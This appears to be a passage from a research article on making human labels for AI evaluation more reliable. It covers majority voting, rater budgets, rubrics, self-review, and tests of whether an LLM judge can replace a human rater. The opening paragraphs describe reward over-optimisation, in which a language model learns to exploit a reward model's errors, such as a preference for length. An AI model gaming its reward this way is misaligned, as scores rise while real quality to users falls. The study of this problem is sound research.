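A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs also doesn't show what happens when developers search for the answers it scores highest. Wu had each DeBERTa reward model pick the best of up to 64 answers to 200 prompts, then scored the picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the less the picks improved on a random choice, and at 50% they didn't improve on it. Yet the scores each reward model gave its own picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. Because a reward model scored the picks, we don't know how much of the difference people would have noticed.

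Choosing the answer with the highest score makes that score misleading, because an answer can rank first by being good or by being overrated. Suppose the answers' true quality and the reward model's errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 answers will beat the average by about 3.3 on the reward model's scale, but by only 1.7 in quality. With a perfect reward model, the top answer would be 2.3 better than average.

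In this example, quality still improves, but by less than the score. In practice, quality can fall as the score rises, which researchers call over-optimisation. *AlpacaFarm* found that as models trained on human labels earned higher rewards, they won more comparisons up to a point, and then fewer. Models trained on the verdicts of a single GPT-4 prompt showed no such decline. The decline returned when the researchers used 13 simulated raters and flipped 25% of their verdicts, and it seemed to occur with the flips alone.

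Random labelling errors could cause a lasting decline because the reward model doesn't change after training. A rater who wrongly prefers a long answer may choose differently next time, but a reward model that has learned the mistake will repeat it every time, and a language model can learn to exploit it. Wu's results offer some support for this, as the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 to 0.29 when the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 30%.

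*AlpacaFarm* set the 25% flip rate to imitate human variability and did not measure it by having raters judge the same pairs twice. At that rate, repeated verdicts on the same pair would differ 37.5% of the time, more than in either of the repeat studies of AI answers. The simulated raters also disagreed with their own majority more often than people did, at 43% against 35%. The experiment shows that inconsistent labels can produce over-optimisation, but raters as consistent as SciArena's might cause much less of it.

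## Ways to get a more reliable human reference

The right remedy depends on why judgements vary. Asking more people corrects for occasional mistakes but doesn't clarify a vague question, and a clearer question won't settle a difference in taste. *Data Annotation as Measurement* lists five sources of problems in human labels: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the rater's identity. These can look alike in the finished data, even though they need different fixes.

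### More verdicts per pair

The usual protection against slips is to ask several raters and keep the majority's choice. Suppose each rater independently gets 20% of pairs wrong. With three raters, all three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of pairs and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on about 90%. With five raters, the majority is right on about 94%.

Researchers can get the same labels as from three raters with fewer verdicts if they ask a third rater only when the first two disagree. At this error rate, the first two disagree on 32% of pairs, so each pair needs 2.3 verdicts on average. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) predict which responses are likely to be in the minority and cancel them in advance. On two sets of images, they cut over 35% of the repeat labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels. The reduction would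 probably be smaller for close pairs of AI reports, because raters disagree on them more often.

A pilot can show how many raters a project needs. *PainterBench* (2026), in which people score drawings for creativity, uses the Spearman-Brown formula. If two raters' scores correlate at ρ, the average of *k* raters' scores has a reliability of *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). In an earlier collection of drawings ρ was 0.39, so eight raters would give a reliability of 0.84. The researchers also ran their own pilot on 30 drawings. Because so few drawings give only a rough estimate of ρ, they planned for the low end of the estimate and used 12 raters per drawing.

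Adding new raters usually improves reliability more than asking the same rater again, because repeats correct only slips, where a verdict goes against the rater's own preference. SciArena's experts slipped on at most about 3% of verdicts, but two experts had opposite settled preferences on about 14% of pairs. If those differences are independent, one verdict matches the typical expert's preference on 90% of pairs. Taking the majority of three verdicts raises this to 92% if they all come from the same expert, and to 97% if they come from three different experts.

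Asking the same raters to judge a pair again works better than adding raters when most of the variation is occasion noise (changes in one rater's verdicts from one occasion to the next), provided that the raters have forgotten their first verdicts. Repeat judgements are also the only option for personalised answers, since only the user can say which answer they would like to receive. Neither method removes a bias that raters share, because the extra verdicts have the same bias.

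### More verdicts or more pairs

Each extra verdict on a pair that has already been judged leaves one fewer for new pairs. The table shows what a researcher needs to detect a given lead of one LLM judge over another when raters' error rate is 0.2. Both multiples are relative to what the researcher would need with single, error-free labels.

| Verdicts per pair | Majority is right | Pairs needed | Verdicts needed |
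|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 × | 2.8 × |
| 3 | 90% | 1.6 × | 4.8 × |
| 5 | 94% | 1.3 × | 6.4 × |

Collecting one verdict per pair on many pairs is therefore the fastest way to find the better judge, even though each label is less trustworthy. But this assumes that new pairs take no time to prepare. If preparing a pair takes more than about 1.7 times as long as judging it, collecting three verdicts per pair is faster. Three verdicts are also useful when researchers want to inspect individual labels.

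In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) similarly found that, in machine translation, one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. They measured stability by sampling simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators and checking how often a second study agreed with the direction of every significant difference in the first. They also recommend having the same rater score every system's translation of a document, so that a harsh rater is equally harsh on all of them.

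*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this. It found that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible. This is probably because it simulates repeated responses from the models as well as the raters, so the extra responses also average out randomness in the models. That randomness is absent when raters compare two fixed answers.

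*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one dataset and from 9 to 20 in another.

### Narrower questions

Researchers can ask pass/fail questions, such as whether a report contains the right total, instead of asking which report is better. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks, uses an average of 71 pass/fail criteria per task. One task, a report on which council buildings in Nottingham best suit solar panels, has 62.

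Three experts independently graded one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks. Any two of them agreed on 99.8% of the criteria, compared with 71% for overall preferences in GDPval. Singh and colleagues expected almost complete agreement because the criteria are factual checks that usually state the correct value. They tested only the more heavily weighted criteria, so the figure may not apply to minor ones about formatting.

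Reviewers can still disagree when the questions are yes-or-no. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that write software, two reviewers labelled the same 32 runs. They agreed every time on whether the agent had observed the relevant behaviour on screen, but less often on whether it had interpreted the behaviour or diagnosed the problem. Many of these disagreements were about whether to record a step as "not observed" or "unknown".

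Raters who follow a rubric, meaning a fixed list of criteria, can't penalise a mistake that the rubric's author didn't foresee. They may also have no way to reward a report for being easy to follow. Somebody also has to decide how much each criterion counts, and that decision can change which report wins even when the raters agree on every criterion. In the polysemy example, every rater might agree that Claude has the right month and that o3 explains the measurement better. Claude wins if the month is worth 4 points and the explanation 3, but o3 wins if those points are swapped.

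In *MKA*, an expert wrote the criteria and weights for each task, and a second expert in the same occupation reviewed the task. The three graders' near-perfect agreement therefore doesn't show that they would have chosen the same weights.

Researchers could learn the weights from raters' preferences instead. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, an LLM judge predicted people's strong preferences 58.1% of the time without explicit criteria and 59.6% with them. A model that learned how much each criterion mattered reached 72.8%. But its two largest weights were for more headings and greater length, so learning weights from votes can bring back the surface preferences that a rubric was supposed to keep out.

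Rubrics also take a lot of expert time. Each *MKA* task took an expert three to eight hours, including collecting the files and producing a model solution. That time is easier to justify when many AI models will attempt the same tasks. Even then, reliable labels may not separate close models. On the harder criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 led Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.5. That uncertainty comes from the limited number of tasks, so more careful grading wouldn't remove it.

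### Marking errors side by side

A compromise is to have raters mark the errors in both answers while comparing them. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested this with professional translators, using three formats: marking errors in a single translation, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two translations without marking errors.

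When the same error appears in two translations, a consistent translator should mark it in both. The first two rows show how often translators did so.

| | One at a time | Side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Agreement between translators (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
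| Agreement between translators (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Time, relative to one at a time | – | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Part of the rise is unsurprising, because a translator who sees the same phrase twice on one screen can easily mark it both times. But consistency also rose by 18 to 20 points between translations that nobody had seen together. Practice may have helped, since the same translators had done the one-at-a-time marking a year earlier. Agreement between translators, which matters more for a gold label, improved much less.

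Researchers could collect three plain choices in the time one marked comparison takes. If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single verdict, the Spearman-Brown formula gives three combined choices a reliability of just under 0.5, higher than either figure for marked comparisons. Plain choices are therefore a better use of time when the goal is to rank systems. Marked errors are more useful when someone will want to check later why an answer lost.

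### Second looks

Raters can also review their own work. In *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose several labels for a pair, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they judged whether every label and reason made sense, including their own, without being told who had written them.

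In a second round, raters reviewed the reasons given for the labels and did not approve 11% of their own. Removing the labels attached to those reasons raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels with reasons that at least two of the other three raters approved instead raised it to 0.69. The second round took each rater about 15 hours, on top of 26 for the first.

The raters saw the alternatives while reviewing reasons and didn't relabel the sentences from scratch, so the 11% is not a reversal rate. The sentences also came from a set chosen because of earlier disagreement.

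Some of the rise in agreement is built into the method. Deleting labels that other raters reject leaves labels that they share, so alpha could rise even if the others were wrong. One item paired the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each with the statement that they can cost as much as $5. One rater called this a contradiction but rejected the label on self-review, perhaps after noticing that a low minimum price doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three raters accepted the label, so peer review would have kept what looks like a mistake.

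The procedure limits pressure to conform because raters worked separately, didn't know whose reasons they were reading and never had to settle on one label. After peer review, the items still had 1.28 labels each on average. But raters could see how many reasons supported each label, which may have swayed them. Researchers could test for this by using AI answers with planted mistakes and hiding the other raters' reasons from half the group. If the reasons help raters find the truth, those who see them should catch more of the mistakes, not just agree with each other more.

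An adjudicator examines and settles only the disputed items. In *CUA-SWE*, adjudicating 110 entries on which the two reviewers differed changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels. Even a perfect adjudicator would miss the mistakes that both raters made. If two raters each have an error rate of 0.2, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%. An adjudicator who errs on one disputed pair in ten brings the final error rate down to 7.2%, including that 4%, compared with 10.4% for an ordinary third rater.

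### Keeping only the steady verdicts

Discarding doubtful verdicts raises reliability at no extra cost, but it changes what the benchmark measures. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept 291 strong preferences out of the 673 that had a winner, so its model's 72.8% accuracy applies to fewer than half of the preferences people expressed. If the model were right on, say, 55% of the slight preferences, its accuracy across all 673 would be about 63%.

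This kind of selection makes sense for training data if the discarded labels are mostly noise. But in a test set, it removes the close pairs, where developers most need to know how a judge performs. Researchers can avoid this by keeping every pair and reporting strong and slight preferences separately.

Discarding inconsistent raters is risky too, because each rater usually repeats only a few pairs. If every rater in a project had a 20% chance of reversing their choice on each repeated pair, and the researchers dropped anyone who reversed on at least four of ten, they would lose about one rater in eight by chance.

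Screening raters in advance doesn't look promising either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in raters' consistency. Failing a catch item, such as a pair of identical answers, is a better reason to exclude a rater.

### What to publish

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking every label would be expensive, and suggest repeating a small subset of items. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* is a good model for reporting the results because it separately reports agreement between raters, each rater's consistency on repeated pairs, and performance on catch items.

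The figures also need intervals, as James recommends for agreement measures. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) had people score the main sections of 50 research papers twice. They repeated their top choice in 74% of cases (interval 62% to 86%), while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 92% (interval 84% to 98%). A full report would also state how many raters repeated their judgements, how long they waited before doing so and whether the answers were shown in a different order, and would include a table comparing first and second verdicts.

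Raters should be able to call a tie. Song and colleagues' translators chose "about the same" in 16% to 19% of cases when they had that option. When they scored each translation separately, the scores were equal in only about 7% of cases. Many of the extra winners under separate scoring probably arose because a translator marked an error in one translation but missed the same error in the other.

Where several raters judge a pair, researchers can publish how the votes split instead of a single gold label. If six of ten raters prefer A, a judge that picks A scores 0.6 and one that picks B scores 0.4. Readers can then calculate the best possible score on the benchmark, which is the average share of raters in the majority. But this maximum is too high when panels are small. If three raters choose by coin toss, the average majority share is 75%, even though no judge could predict their next verdict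 more than half the time.

### Testing whether an LLM can replace a rater

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an LLM judge is good enough to stand in for a person, which an agreement rate doesn't show. The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the LLM or that rater agrees more closely with the others. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

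Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo judge 100 pairs, and researchers leave Ada out. The LLM matches Ben and Cleo better than Ada does on 15 pairs, Ada matches them better on 20, and the two do equally well on 65. The LLM is therefore at least as good as Ada on 80% of pairs, and Ada is at least as good as the LLM on 85%. Because an LLM is cheaper, Calderon and colleagues allow it to trail by a margin of 20 points for experts and 10 for crowd workers. The gap of 5 points is significantly smaller than 20 but not significantly smaller than 10, so the LLM counts as beating Ada if she is an expert but not if she is a crowd worker. To pass overall, the LLM has to beat at least half of the raters, after a correction for running several tests.

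On MT-bench, none of the six LLMs, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed when given only basic instructions. Newer models have since overtaken them.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to projects in which different people judge different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the LLM's and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The LLM passes if it is clear that the replacement raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. For example, in MultiPref, a set of human preferences between AI answers, alpha was 0.28, so disagreement was 0.72 and alpha could fall by up to about 0.07. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33.

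The 18 LLMs passed the test in 35% of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 47% when each used its best instructions. About 100 items were often sufficient for the test. One image dataset also had known correct labels, so the test itself could be checked against them. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate set-ups did.

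Passing means that an LLM is an acceptable substitute for one more rater from the same pool, so the result inherits the pool's weaknesses. An LLM that shares the raters' liking for long answers will pass more easily. The allowance also grows as raters disagree more, and in simulations even random labels began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI-generated outputs fell below that threshold. Neither test uses repeat judgements, so neither can separate a rater's own inconsistency from differences in taste between raters.

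### A budget of 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a team can afford 1,000 verdicts to compare existing answers from two AI models. It hires 50 raters to give 20 verdicts each.

| Use | Verdicts | Per rater |
|---|---|---|
| First verdicts on new pairs | 700 | 14 |
| A second rater on 150 of those pairs | 150 | 3 |
| The original rater again on the same 150, at least two weeks later | 150 | 3 |

If all 1,000 verdicts were on new pairs, the team could measure a win rate to within about 3.1 percentage points. With 700, the margin is 3.7 points, so the checks reduce precision only slightly. The team should choose the 150 pairs at random and swap the answers' positions in half of the repeats, though a sample this small would reveal only a large position effect. If each pair took hours to prepare, the team might instead have three raters judge each of 280 pairs and use the other 160 verdicts for repeats.

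Say the original raters reverse their verdicts on 27 of the 150 pairs, or 18%, and there are no ties. Allowing for a modest correlation between results from the same person, the 95% interval is about 12% to 26%. Under the simple model, a reversal rate of 18% corresponds to an error rate of 0.10, with a range of 0.06 to 0.16. The team can use this error rate to correct the win rate. If one model won 60% of the first verdicts, raters' settled preferences favour it on about (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 62.5% of pairs.

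If the original raters reverse their own judgements on 27 pairs and the second raters disagree with them on 42, occasion noise accounts for roughly 27/42, or 64%, of the variation. The team would then do well to try narrower questions or more reading time. If the original raters reversed on only 9 pairs, the share would be 21% and most of the disagreement would be lasting. The team would then have to publish the split or decide whose preferences the benchmark should represent.
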